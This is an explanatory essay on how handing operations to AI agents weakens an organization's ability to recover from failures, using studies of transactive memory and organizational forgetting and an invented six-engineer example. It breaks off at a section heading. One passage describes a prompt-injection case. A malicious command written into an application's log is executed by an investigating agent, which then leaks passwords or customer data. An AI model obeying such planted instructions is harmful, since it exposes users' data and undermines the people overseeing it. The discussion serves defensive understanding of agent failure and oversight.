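# How delegating operations to AI agents erodes an organization's ability to recover from their failures

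## What recovery requires and which operations agents now perform

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as changing code or restarting servers, with little step-by-step instruction. Companies now use agents to write, deploy, monitor and repair software, work that engineers did until recently. If an agent that runs part of an organization fails, it is hard to say who can fix the problem and with what knowledge, because engineers used to learn much of what they needed by doing the work the agents have taken over.

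An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a working system that someone or something must resolve. A routine incident has a known cause and a known remedy. For example, a disk fills up with old log files and someone deletes them. In a novel incident, people have to work out the cause, the remedy or both. Recovery is everything from noticing the incident to learning from it. Recovery time runs from the start of the incident until service is restored. Recovery competence is the ability of an organization's people to carry out recovery, with or without the agent.

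### The five steps of recovery

Recovery requires detecting a failure, diagnosing it, containing the damage, restoring service and learning from what happened. These steps overlap, and responders often contain a failure before they understand it. Great Circle, a consultancy that sells help with incident management, illustrates what the steps demand with an example that involves no AI. A website's auto-scaler, a program that adds web servers when traffic rises, starts so many servers at once that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The new servers time out before they are ready, shut down and try again, and each attempt adds to the load on the database.

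To detect this, someone needs to know what normal looks like. A rising server count is normal on a busy morning, so an alarm on that number alone would go off every day. The sign of trouble is that the count keeps rising while none of the new servers starts serving visitors.

Diagnosis depends on knowing how the parts rely on one another. Adding web servers makes things worse here, even though the site appears to be short of them. A responder will see this only if they know that each new server opens database connections and loads data into its cache as it starts. It also helps to know what changed recently and why. If a colleague shortened the start-up time limit last week, that may be the cause, but if they did it to fix another problem, reversing it will bring that problem back.

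Containment here probably means switching off the auto-scaler. Someone has to know the switch exists, have permission to use it, and have some idea of what else will stop working.

The quickest way to restore service is often a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier working state. Responders must know a rollback's limits beforehand. Resetting the time limit would not relieve an already overloaded database, so the engineers might have to let servers connect a few at a time. Reverting a program to an older version does not restore data that the newer version deleted. Responders then need to know whom to call, whether that is the person who understands the database, the outside supplier, or the manager who can agree to take the site offline for an hour.

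The learning step turns a novel incident into a routine one. The team reconstructs what happened, repairs the weakness and writes or corrects a runbook, which is a set of instructions for handling a known kind of incident. The next responder can then follow the runbook without repeating the investigation.

Runbooks do not contain everything engineers need for recovery. *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a set of conference slides by Budichenko, describes the usual investigation as a sequence in which an alert fires and the engineer checks the playbook (another word for a runbook), collects context, correlates the evidence and applies a fix. Budichenko lists "knowledge about the system", alongside alerts and monitoring tools, as something the whole sequence relies on. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people show it in doing a task but cannot fully write it down. An engineer may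 sense that a graph is wrong well before being able to say why. Great Circle argues that engineers acquire this feel as a by-product of deploying, tuning and troubleshooting. This is a practitioner's observation without measurements behind it, and the firm has services to sell, but it does explain why a company with complete documentation could still be slow to recover.

### How an agent's failure changes the steps

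Suppose an agent now adjusts the auto-scaler, monitors the site and makes repairs. The agent might make an error or be unavailable, or people might have reason not to trust it. Each situation makes different recovery steps harder.

After an error, the agent is still running and may be able to help undo the damage, and there is usually some log of its actions. But diagnosis becomes much harder, more so than the other steps, because no colleague remembers making the change or can explain its purpose, and the reason may be recorded only in the agent's own output, if anywhere. Detection also becomes harder when one agent both makes the changes and monitors for problems, because whatever led it to misjudge the change can also lead it to misjudge the symptoms. If the agent has made fifty more changes on top of the bad one, a rollback has to undo the bad change without breaking the others.

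InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, which covers a discussion at an event run by the company Uptime Labs, reports a worry that responders join after an AI tool has done much of the initial investigation, and so lack the context they would have gathered themselves. In research that J. Paul Reed discussed there, people given a correct AI diagnosis did substantially better than people working alone, but those given a wrong diagnosis did worse than if they had had no AI. InfoQ gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how often the harm from wrong diagnoses would outweigh the benefit of correct ones.

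An unavailable agent is a less puzzling failure. The system it looked after may still be working when the agent stops, but people must immediately take over every step the agent used to perform, beginning with detection. If the agent was doing the monitoring, there may be nobody watching. Containment and restoration then depend on practical matters such as whether anyone still has the right passwords and remembers the commands. The cause can lie outside the organization. *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?* (2026), a webinar notice from the incident software company incident.io, lists three ways in which the supplier of an AI model can cause trouble: it goes down, it limits how many requests a customer may make, or its model starts to behave differently. The notice describes the resulting internal incidents as ones "nobody has a runbook for". A change in the model's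 behavior is harder to notice because the model still answers, so an organization may take it for a working agent for some time.

Recovery is hardest when the agent still works and responds but people cannot trust it. Budichenko describes one way this can happen, in which an attacker gets an application to write a malicious command into its own log. An agent that reads the log to investigate an incident mistakes the command for an instruction, carries it out and leaks passwords or customer data. All five steps then get harder, because much of the evidence has passed through the agent. Its log summaries, the alarms it configured and the repairs it has already made are all suspect. Containment means withdrawing the agent's access, so the organization must also recover without its help. To roll back to a state from before the trouble began, people need to know when it began and everything the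 agent has touched since. When they review the incident to learn from it, they cannot rely on the agent's own explanation.

How much people need to understand to recover therefore depends on the situation. After a plain error, they may need only enough understanding to check the agent's proposed repair, but when they cannot trust the agent, they need enough to recover without relying on anything it tells them.

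### How much work organizations have handed over

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is one of the heaviest users of its own product, so other organizations are probably some way behind it.

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, up from 80% in June, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, respectively. Montoro took the September figure from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Montoro also reported that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's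 work instead of writing line by line. The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of edits. Montoro notes that it also does not specify how much of Claude's code is deployed without human changes.

For recovery, the volume of code may matter more than the percentage. An engineer who could reread a day's code in ten minutes in 2024 would need seven and a half hours to read 45 times as much. Claude has therefore taken on some of the reading too. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change at Anthropic, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. When the company reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai site, it found that this reviewer would have caught, before release, roughly a third of the bugs behind them, which its engineers had missed. The reviewer helps prevent failures, but it also means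 that people need to read fewer changes to keep the system running.

Code is only part of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an attempt to track how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs, and how well people can oversee the agents and intervene. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of that work as of August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform. Anthropic screens each action before the agent carries it out. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or just over 21,000. A team of people could conceivably investigate that many, but not the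 billion that went through.

These shares do not measure how much work people have handed over entirely. In a survey of its own staff that predates the September figures, Anthropic found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work, yet most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The rest involved active supervision and checking. The share they can fully delegate has very likely risen since, but an engineer who specifies a change, questions the result and tests it may still know the system quite well without having written any of the code.

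There is less evidence from outside Anthropic, but it suggests the same trend. Anthropic noted in an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, that the share of projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Vendors also sell AI tools for the recovery work itself. According to InfoQ, these tools now summarize the discussion among responders, analyze unfamiliar code, suggest remedies and draft the code changes to carry them out. Budichenko lists products from Datadog, PagerDuty, Grafana, Amazon and others. Some are sold as an "AI SRE", an agent that does the job of a site reliability engineer, the person who keeps a service running. Great Circle reports that the AI SRE barely existed as a product two years earlier and that every vendor in the field now offers one. It also cites the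 engineer Fred Hebert, who points out that vendors present coding assistants as partners to a developer who stays in charge, but pitch operations tools as a replacement for the work, with slogans such as "machines on-call for humans".

It is much less clear how often these tools fix an incident with no person involved, and neither Budichenko nor Great Circle gives a count. Budichenko reports that 62% of organizations have started implementing such tools and 49% are running pilots, but gives no source for either number. The slides add an agent to the investigation sequence, and the last step then reads "Fix (?)". Budichenko advises relying on agents to sort alerts and do initial analysis, and verifying their work on novel incidents and on any high-risk action.

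### The claim, and two others close to it

The claim is that when an organization delegates operations to AI agents, its people lose the knowledge they need to recover from failures, or never gain it. Incidents that the agents cannot resolve would then last longer than if people had kept doing some of the work.

Average recovery time is a poor test of an organization's ability to recover, because it can improve while the worst incidents get longer. A hypothetical company has 100 incidents a year. People resolve the 95 routine ones in an hour each and the five novel ones in ten hours each, for an average of 1.45 hours. An agent then cuts the routine incidents to six minutes each, but the engineers, now out of touch with the system, need twenty hours for each novel one. The average falls to about 1.1 hours, even though the novel incidents take twice as long.

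A separate claim is that agents cause more failures. According to the Uptime Labs discussion that InfoQ covered, the number of incidents depends on how many changes a team makes and how likely each one is to introduce a failure. Agents increase the number of changes. They might raise or lower the probability of failure, and Anthropic's result with its automated reviewer is some evidence that they can lower it. If a company made ten times as many changes, each a tenth as likely to fail, it would have the same number of incidents as before. Total downtime also depends on how long each incident lasts, which recovery competence affects. Relying on an agent that rarely fails could still leave an organization poorly prepared to recover when it does.

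A company can keep every engineer on the payroll and still lose the knowledge it needs to recover from failures if the engineers stop doing the tasks that gave them that knowledge. In economic research from January 2026, Anthropic looked at what would remain of various occupations without the tasks that Claude performs. Travel agents would be left with less skilled work, because they would lose complex planning but still handle ticket purchases and payments. This would not happen to property managers, who would still negotiate contracts but no longer do the bookkeeping. For an operations team, the comparable question is whether people can still learn how the system works from the tasks that remain.

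## How a group keeps track of who knows what, and what an agent changes

No engineer on a sizable team understands every service, so when something breaks, the responder often needs to know whom to ask before they need any fact about the system. Groups keep track of who knows what without much thought. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner developed a theory of how couples do this, and other researchers have since applied it to air traffic controllers, anesthesia teams and software developers. An agent that answers the questions colleagues used to ask each other can weaken the team's knowledge of whom to call.

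### How the directory works

Wegner started from the observation that a couple can remember more than either partner can alone. One partner may not know where the candles are, yet find them in a blackout by asking the other. A transactive memory system is a group's divided store of knowledge together with its directory, the shared awareness of who knows what. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compare it to a set of computers with separate memories. Each machine can use what the others hold if it keeps a short, current record of their contents. People do something similar when each learns in outline what a colleague knows in detail.

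In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, Wegner (1995) names three processes that keep such a system going: directory updating (learning who knows what), information allocation (giving an item to the person who should remember it) and retrieval coordination (using the directory to plan how to find it again). Suppose a bank writes to an operations team that it will change its security certificates in March. Whoever opens the message forwards it to the payments engineer, who remembers it. When payments fail in March, a responder who never saw the message knows to ask that engineer. The answer also updates the directory. If the engineer knows nothing about certificates, the responder will ask somebody else next time.

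People first fill in the directory for strangers by guessing what they know from things like age and sex. Later they agree on who handles what, so the partner who takes on the bills becomes the source on money. They also infer expertise from what others reveal about themselves and from access to information, assuming that whoever heard about something first, or dealt with it longest or most recently, knows most about it. Access probably matters a lot in operations, where the natural person to ask about a broken service is whoever fixed it last time.

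The system is vulnerable when responsibilities shift. If one partner has always remembered the directions on trips and the other suddenly starts to, both may remember them, or neither may, because each expects the other to do it. Wegner and colleagues tested a version of this with 59 dating couples. They paired some people with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 items from seven subjects, such as science, food and television, without talking. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which subjects and gave the rest no plan. They counted an item as recalled if either partner later wrote it down.

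Without a plan, couples recalled 31.4 items on average and strangers 27.6. With a plan, strangers improved to 30.1 and couples dropped to 23.8. The couples' lead without a plan is statistically weak, as Wegner and colleagues admit. Their drop with a plan is much larger, about a quarter, and left them well behind the strangers. The experiment took only one session, so the couples had no time to get used to the new arrangement. Still, a company that introduces an agent also imposes a new division of knowledge on an existing one, and it rarely tells people what they should keep remembering.

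### Three signs that count only together

Researchers often shorten the definition to "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, object that this omits two conditions. Members must also know different things, or they gain little from asking each other. They must also keep exchanging knowledge, which corrects the directory and sometimes produces knowledge that no member had before. For example, an engineer who knows the network and another who knows the database may work out together why a fault appears only on Monday mornings, which neither could have done alone.

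A directory in people's heads is hard to observe. Researchers can test for it directly in a laboratory, but in workplaces they usually infer the transactive memory system from three signs: specialization (members hold different knowledge), credibility (they rely on one another's knowledge), and coordination (they combine it smoothly). In 2003, Lewis published a scale that measures all three. The scale is based on the assumption that the system is their hidden cause, so if a group scores high on all three, such a system is the most likely explanation.

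A high score on one sign is weak evidence that a group's members know who knows what. A group with a strict plan or a firm hierarchy may coordinate very well with hardly any such knowledge. Similarly, an operations team could look well coordinated because an agent hands out tasks and summarizes the discussion, even if its members know less and less about each other.

Lewis and Herndon also predict that a transactive memory system helps most with work that people can divide, that involves carrying out actions, and that has a shared goal and a demonstrably right answer. Recovery fits this description closely, since people can check whether the service is back. But these are propositions for future research to test, and Lewis and Herndon cite a study that points the other way. It found that groups formed on the spot to respond to disasters coordinated and performed well without the usual features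 of a developed system. A team with a poor directory may therefore still recover, particularly if its members are good at working with people they do not know.

### Groups that trained together and groups that lost a member

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) reported the founding experiment on work groups in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three. People who had trained in a group stayed in it, and those who had trained individually joined new groups. Each group recalled the assembly procedure and then built a radio.

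The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. To find out why, Liang and colleagues used videotapes of the groups to compare several cognitive and social explanations. Training together helped mainly because it gave the groups a transactive memory system. According to Lewis and Herndon, later laboratory and field studies have consistently found that groups with such a system perform better. But the radio task had known steps, so it resembles a routine incident much more than a novel one.

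Engineers who each learn a procedure by asking an agent are roughly like the people who trained alone. All of them may have learned it, but none has seen which colleague understood the difficult part. This is an analogy, since Liang and colleagues did not test learning from an agent, but it suggests that an agent could teach individuals very well and still leave their team worse prepared than if they had learned together.

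Turnover can make an established directory wrong. In a 2007 laboratory experiment that Lewis and Herndon summarize, groups developed a transactive memory system and then had one member replaced. They tended to keep using the old division of knowledge, and did worse on an assembly task as a result. This was due more to how members passed knowledge to each other and retrieved it than to gaps in what the group knew. When the experimenters coached groups to pause and think about what their members now knew, the problem disappeared, and these groups did better than groups whose membership had never changed.

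That is encouraging because it means a short conversation can repair an outdated directory. But the groups in the experiment could see that someone had left. When an agent takes over a colleague's work, the colleague is still at their desk, so nothing prompts the team to reconsider whom it relies on for what. A conversation also helps only if someone taking part has the knowledge.

### A team of six

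An invented example shows how the entries can go wrong. Ines, Marek, Joyce, Tunde, Hal and Rosa are the six engineers at a company that sells concert tickets. In January, when they know whom to ask about each service, the company brings in an agent that answers questions about the systems and makes most of the changes to them. In June, Joyce moves to another department and Wen replaces her. By December, the directory in people's heads compares with the facts as follows.

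| Service | Whom the team would ask | The facts in December |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Ines | Ines still deals with the bank and knows the service well |
| Releases | Rosa | Rosa still approves every release |
| Login | Marek | Marek knows the version that the agent replaced in April |
| Search | Tunde | Tunde knows the basics; Hal upgraded it with the agent in the fall and knows it best |
| Database | Joyce | Joyce has left the team, and Wen takes database questions to the agent |
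| Email | The agent | The agent built the service in August, and no engineer has worked on it |

The entries for payments and releases are still right because Ines and Rosa still do work that their colleagues can see. The login entry is stale because Marek's knowledge is out of date, and the search entry is stale because Hal is now the best person to ask. The database entry points to nobody on the team, and so does the email entry whenever the agent is down.

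The team did not notice any of this because its members had mostly stopped asking each other questions. Marek used to get about five a week on login, and when he could not answer one, he and the colleague who asked both learned immediately that he did not know. Now he gets one every two months, so the team can go that long without discovering that he is out of date. Nobody asks Hal about search, so he has no chance to show what he has learned. The record of recent changes lists only the agent, so engineers can no longer find someone to ask by checking who last worked on a service. Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, reviewed 64 studies and concluded that such systems form when people communicate about expertise, which this team now rarely does. On an ordinary day, though, the engineers get their answers in seconds, and Marek can work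 without interruption.

One Tuesday in December, the site starts logging customers out partway through a purchase, and the agent is unavailable because its supplier has an outage. When the agent rewrote login in April, it moved the records of logged-in customers to the data store that search uses. The logouts are happening because that store is now full. Rosa is on call. In January she would have phoned Marek, and he would have been looking in the right place within five minutes. Now he spends 25 minutes looking for the records in the database, where they used to be. The database now seems to be at fault, so Rosa tries Joyce, who replies ten minutes later that she hasn't touched it since June. Wen has always asked the agent. Rosa finally writes to the whole team, and Hal mentions that the search store has been short of space. By then about fifty minutes have passed, and the team is only starting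 the diagnosis.

Hal had the necessary knowledge the whole time, and the team had only lost track of who had it. If the email service had failed instead, Rosa could have made the same calls and found that nobody understood it. Someone would have had to figure out how the service worked from the code and records while it was down.

Losing track of who knows what is usually easier to recover from than losing the knowledge itself, at least in a small team, because a responder can ask everyone. That is much harder during an incident in a company with thousands of engineers. Losing track can also lead to losing the knowledge. If nobody asks Marek about login, he has less reason to keep up with it, and knowledge that people do not use tends to fade, which researchers call knowledge depreciation.

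### Whether an agent can be a member

If an agent is a new team member who knows about every service, the team's directory of who knows what may need only one entry. That depends partly on whether the agent can do what members of a transactive memory system do: hold knowledge that others lack, take in new information for the group, and know enough about colleagues to pass a question on.

According to Lewis and Herndon, earlier technology such as shared document stores and searchable lists of experts improved people's knowledge of who knew what, but did not account for how well groups performed. They attribute this to the systems storing knowledge without reproducing the exchanges through which people refine it and learn from it. An agent that holds a conversation comes closer to such an exchange.

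Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents* that an agent can be a member of the group. They studied MobileCoach, a platform whose conversational agents work with patients and health professionals to change health habits. They concluded that people use an agent as part of the team's memory when it has mastered the task well enough for the task's difficulty. Otherwise, people use it as an external aid, much like a notebook. This is a single early case from health coaching, but a team would plausibly judge an operations agent the same way.

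There is also some evidence from medical diagnosis. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of intensive-care teams with access to a diagnostic AI agent. Teams that drew on the agent as a source of knowledge produced more new hypotheses and their members spoke up more often, but only if the team was already performing well. This suggests that an agent can strengthen a good team's shared memory but cannot supply one to a team that lacks it. Akgun and Toker's own survey covers 891 students who each worked with an AI tool rather than in a team. Experience with the tool was related to critical thinking only indirectly, through the habits of dividing the work with the tool and reworking what it produced.

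Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, found much less evidence of AI acting as a member of the group. They interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for tasks such as writing and programming. The interviewees learned what the tool was good at, but it kept track of their expertise only temporarily. It had no metamemory, meaning a lasting record of what it and others know and do not know. It also acted only when instructed, so the human did nearly all the coordinating. The interviewees felt they had to verify facts from the tool, which they did not feel with human colleagues. They still often asked the tool before they asked a person.

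Some of these findings may not carry over to operations, because an agent that watches a website and starts investigating on its own is not passive, and developers can give agents a stored memory. These questions remain open. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, finds it unclear whether teams of humans and AI could develop a transactive memory system at all. McWilliams and Randolph (2026), in *Trust in AI-Augmented Virtual Teams*, have so far only set out a plan to test how trust in colleagues and trust in an assistant affect knowledge sharing.

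But an agent that qualifies as a member may be a bigger problem for recovery than one that does not. If Hopf and colleagues are right about what qualifies an agent, people will transfer more entries to a better agent. The ticket company lost one entry when Joyce left, but when an agent is down, every entry that points to it fails at once, possibly in every team in the company. If people cannot trust the agent, those entries are worse than having none, because the agent will still answer and its answers may be wrong.

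### The evidence that AI users consult colleagues more

All this assumes that people who turn to AI turn less to each other. *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against that, from a survey of 152 software professionals who all used AI tools. Respondents who were more discerning about AI, meaning they knew which tasks to give it and where their own expertise exceeded it, reported consulting their teammates more often. Someone one standard deviation above average in discernment was typically about 0.25 standard deviations above average in consultation, and discernment accounted for about 6% of the variation in consultation. Respondents who consulted more also saw their team's knowledge as less fragmented.

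This could happen because someone who knows where the tool is weak also knows when to go to a colleague. One respondent said that colleagues now asked each other more specific questions because AI handled the general ones, and a few specific questions might keep a directory as current as many general ones would. Annunziata and colleagues also found that people who worked more closely with AI on coordination saw less fragmented communication in their teams, though they communicated with teammates about as often as others did. Some respondents used AI to document technical decisions and summarize meetings, and these records could be very useful in an incident.

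A cross-sectional survey such as this one questions each person once and compares people with each other. It can show that people who score high on one measure tend to score high on another, but not how a team changed after it adopted AI. If a careful engineer consulted colleagues ten times a week before AI and eight times after, while a careless one went from six to three, a survey taken afterward would find that the careful AI user consults more, but would miss that both consult less than they did. The influence could also run the other way, if teams that talk a lot teach each other to use AI well, or good leadership could produce both. Annunziata and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and call for studies that follow teams over time. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, had already complained that researchers in this field were using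 static measures for something that develops.

Consultation and discernment were not measured very reliably. Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, was about 0.40 for consultation and between 0.38 and 0.52 for discernment, below the usual minimum of 0.70. Annunziata and colleagues attribute this to having only three questions per scale, and rely on a different index that both scales pass. Random noise usually makes a real association look weaker, so the low alphas are no reason to dismiss the link, but they make its size uncertain. The full chain, from discernment through consultation to less fragmented knowledge, was not statistically significant.

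The survey also left out credibility, on the grounds that trust in an AI tool differs from trust in a colleague. By Lewis and Herndon's reasoning, the other two signs alone cannot show whether a team has a transactive memory system. The survey did not test whether people knew the right person to ask, or how their teams handled incidents.

A minority of respondents described AI displacing questions to colleagues, a shift that the overall figures do not show. One wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate", and another that junior staff used to go to senior colleagues and are now more likely to ask AI. These comments are compatible with the main result, because someone can ask AI first and still talk to colleagues often. The comments and the main result together suggest that AI use does not have to stop colleagues from talking to each other, and that its effect depends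 largely on how people use it.

The result may not extend to operations that agents run. Only 12 of the 152 respondents were DevOps engineers, who combine development with operations. Most of the others were using AI while they did development work, so they had problems of their own to bring to a colleague. An engineer whose agent diagnoses and repairs the login service overnight may have nothing to ask a colleague.

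## How an organization's knowledge declines when practice stops

Hal still knew enough to explain the ticket company's outage, but a team that stops practicing can end up with nobody who does. Economists and management researchers call this loss knowledge depreciation or organizational forgetting, and they have measured how fast it happens in shipyards, aircraft plants, pizza stores and ambulance crews. These studies don't cover AI agents, but they measure the loss in units like labor hours and minutes of delay, so we can roughly estimate how recovery time changes when people stop handling most incidents.

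### The learning curve, with forgetting added

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell as the total number built grew. Engineers came to expect a 20% drop with every doubling. If the tenth plane takes 1,000 hours, the twentieth takes 800 and the fortieth 640. This is an 80% learning curve, because each doubling leaves 80% of the hours. The formula is

T = aK^(−b)

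where T is the time per task, K is the stock of experience, a is a constant and b determines how steep the curve is. For an 80% curve, b is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

In Wright's version, K is the number of tasks ever completed, so it can never fall, and a task from twenty years ago counts as much as one from last week. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, finds this hard to believe of Boeing, whose 747s from the early 1970s can hardly have affected its costs in the 1990s as much as more recent ones did. Few of the original workers were likely to be still there. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used a version in which old experience fades:

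K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is the new experience gained in a period, such as the incidents a team handles in a month, and λ is the share of the old stock that the organization retains. Suppose λ is 0.9 and a team starts the month with a stock of 100. If it handles 20 incidents, it ends the month with 110. If it handles none, it ends with 90, and after another idle month it has 81.

K is a count of past work, with older work weighted less. It does not directly measure what anyone knows. It can fall because people forget, people leave, or the work changes and their knowledge no longer fits it.

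### Estimates from shipyards, aircraft, pizza and ambulances

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied the formula to American shipyards of the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge decayed by 15% to 25% a month, according to a passage by Hidalgo that *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3% to 14% of its knowledge left after a year.

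*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used original records from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting in the same case than the 1990 estimate, with a rate that "may well be zero". Later writers take different figures from Thompson's work. Hidalgo gives a loss of 3–6% a month, while *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) gives a survival rate of 35% a year, or a loss of about 8% a month. All of these are far below the 1990 figures, so the best-known case of organizational forgetting is weak evidence that it happens fast.

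Benkard's data on the Lockheed L-1011 airliner are more convincing. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. Labor per plane followed a normal learning curve until the 112th, which took about a sixth as many hours as the first. Labor per plane then rose again. Output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Benkard attributes the rise to turnover, because a manufacturer lays people off when output falls and often has to train different workers when it recovers. Neither a 1977 strike nor the cost of changing the production rate accounted for the rise. Adding forgetting to the formula explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve did not. Benkard's preferred estimate of λ is 0.96 a month, which leaves 61% of the stock after a year.

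Knowledge seems to fade much faster in pizza stores. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) followed 36 stores in Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but the knowledge behind the savings faded quickly. David and Brachet estimate that 5% of it survived a year.

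David and Brachet's own study is the closest to incident response, since ambulance crews also have to work out what is wrong and act quickly. They reconstructed the experience of paramedics in Mississippi from about 613,000 trauma calls, such as car crashes and falls, and measured how long crews took from receiving the alert to reaching the hospital. An ambulance company kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, so about 25% was left after a year. As a check, they ran the paramedic-level analysis on the time between the emergency call and the alert, which paramedics cannot influence. They found no learning or forgetting there, so the main result is less likely to be a statistical accident.

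*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) reports the slowest clear loss, with suppliers losing a little over 16% a year of the quality gains they had made through learning by doing. The half-life in the table is the time it takes to lose half the stock if practice stops completely.

| Setting | Study | Left after a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
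| Wartime shipyards | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3–14% | 2–4 months |
| Pizza stores | Darr and colleagues | 5% | 3 months |
| Ambulance companies | David and Brachet | 24% | 6 months |
| Wartime shipyards | Thompson | 35% or more, possibly all | 8 months or more |
| Airliners | Benkard | 61% | 17 months |
| Suppliers' quality gains | Agrawal and Muthulingam | just under 84% | about 4 years |

### Why the estimates differ

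Some of the spread in the estimates comes from what researchers controlled for. If a shipyard switches to a more complicated ship, its hours go up, and a formula that leaves out the switch will attribute the extra hours to forgetting. Thompson had detailed enough records to allow for changes in what the yards built. Benkard faced the same problem because Lockheed introduced a shorter L-1011 in 1978. The estimate of λ rose when Benkard allowed experience with the older models to be only partly useful for the new one.

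Steady production can also make forgetting hard to detect. Benkard notes that a 20% learning rate with no forgetting and a 25% rate with 5% forgetting might fit the data from a smoothly run military program equally well. Researchers can tell which is right only when output rises and falls, as it did at Lockheed.

Workplaces also differ, probably most of all in staff turnover. David and Brachet could track individual paramedics, which earlier researchers could not do with their workers, and attributed 62% of the forgetting to people leaving. From one quarter to the next, companies retained about 77% of the experience of paramedics who stayed, but only 37% of the experience of those who had left. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers claim vacant jobs and displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so one opening could move up to ten people into work that was new to them.

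A company that hands operations to agents but keeps its engineers would avoid only the part of the loss caused by turnover. An ambulance company that retains 77% of its experience each quarter would have about 35% left after a year without calls, even if nobody quit.

How long knowledge lasts also depends on where it is kept. Agrawal and Muthulingam found that quality gains lasted longer when they were built into technology than when they depended on routines or people. An automatic check that blocks a faulty change keeps working after everyone has forgotten why it was added. This favors automation, because an agent that turns each repair into a permanent safeguard would preserve some knowledge that people would have lost.

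None of these studies estimates λ for a team that runs software. The ambulance figure may be the best guess because the work is similar. But human anatomy does not change, and Lockheed hardly changed its production process once it was under way, whereas software teams change their systems constantly and agents let them do it faster. That would make old experience lose its value sooner.

### When an agent takes nine incidents in ten

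Suppose a team handles 20 incidents a month, month after month. Its stock of experience settles at the level where the monthly loss, (1−λ)K, equals the monthly gain, q:

K = q/(1−λ)

If the retention rate λ is 0.96, the stock settles at 20/0.04, or 500. If λ is 0.75, the lowest of the shipyard figures, it settles at 80. If an agent then handles 90% of the incidents and leaves the team two a month, the stock eventually falls to 50 in the first case and 8 in the second, a 90% drop in both. The retention rate affects how fast the stock falls but not the percentage that is eventually lost.

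On an 80% learning curve, a tenfold fall in experience makes each task take 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times as long. An incident that used to take the team an hour would take a little over two hours. The next table shows how that duration changes over time.

| Months after the handover | Stock left, λ = 0.75 | Recovery time | Stock left, λ = 0.96 | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 min | 100% | 60 min |
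| 6 | 26% | 93 min | 80% | 64 min |
| 12 | 13% | 116 min | 65% | 69 min |
| 24 | 10% | 126 min | 44% | 78 min |
| 60 | 10% | 126 min | 18% | 105 min |

The half-life is 2.4 months when λ is 0.75 and 17 months when it is 0.96. Fast forgetting does more damage in the first year, but people would probably notice it. With slow forgetting, the team loses over a third of its experience in a year, but recovery takes only nine minutes longer, and incidents vary so much that a manager could easily miss the increase. If the company later gave all the work back to its engineers, they would need another 17 months to regain half of what they had lost.

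The doubling of recovery time should not be treated as a forecast, because it depends heavily on the 80% curve, and the evidence on how steep the curve should be is poor. When Benkard allowed for forgetting, he estimated that the learning rate at Lockheed was 35–40% per doubling of experience, rather than the 20% of an 80% curve. At that rate, a tenfold fall in experience would make the work take four to five and a half times as long. The effect was much smaller for the paramedics David and Brachet studied. Their b was only about 0.035, so a tenfold fall would add roughly three minutes to an average call of 36 minutes. However, much of an ambulance call is driving, which experience can shorten only to a limited extent, and diagnosing a broken system may be more like the parts of the call that depend on skill.

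The calculation also leaves out some things that would make the decline smaller. People learn something from reviewing an agent's repairs, even if they learn less than from making repairs themselves. The formula also depends on the number of incidents people handle, not their share of the total. If a company using agents makes so many more changes that its incidents rise from 20 a month to 200, people who handle a tenth of them get as much practice as before.

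Some old experience is also worth losing. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that companies sometimes need to forget knowledge that ties them to the past. The formula would count Marek's memory of how login used to work as an asset, even though it led him to spend 25 minutes searching the database during the login outage.

### Whether routine incidents prepare people for novel ones

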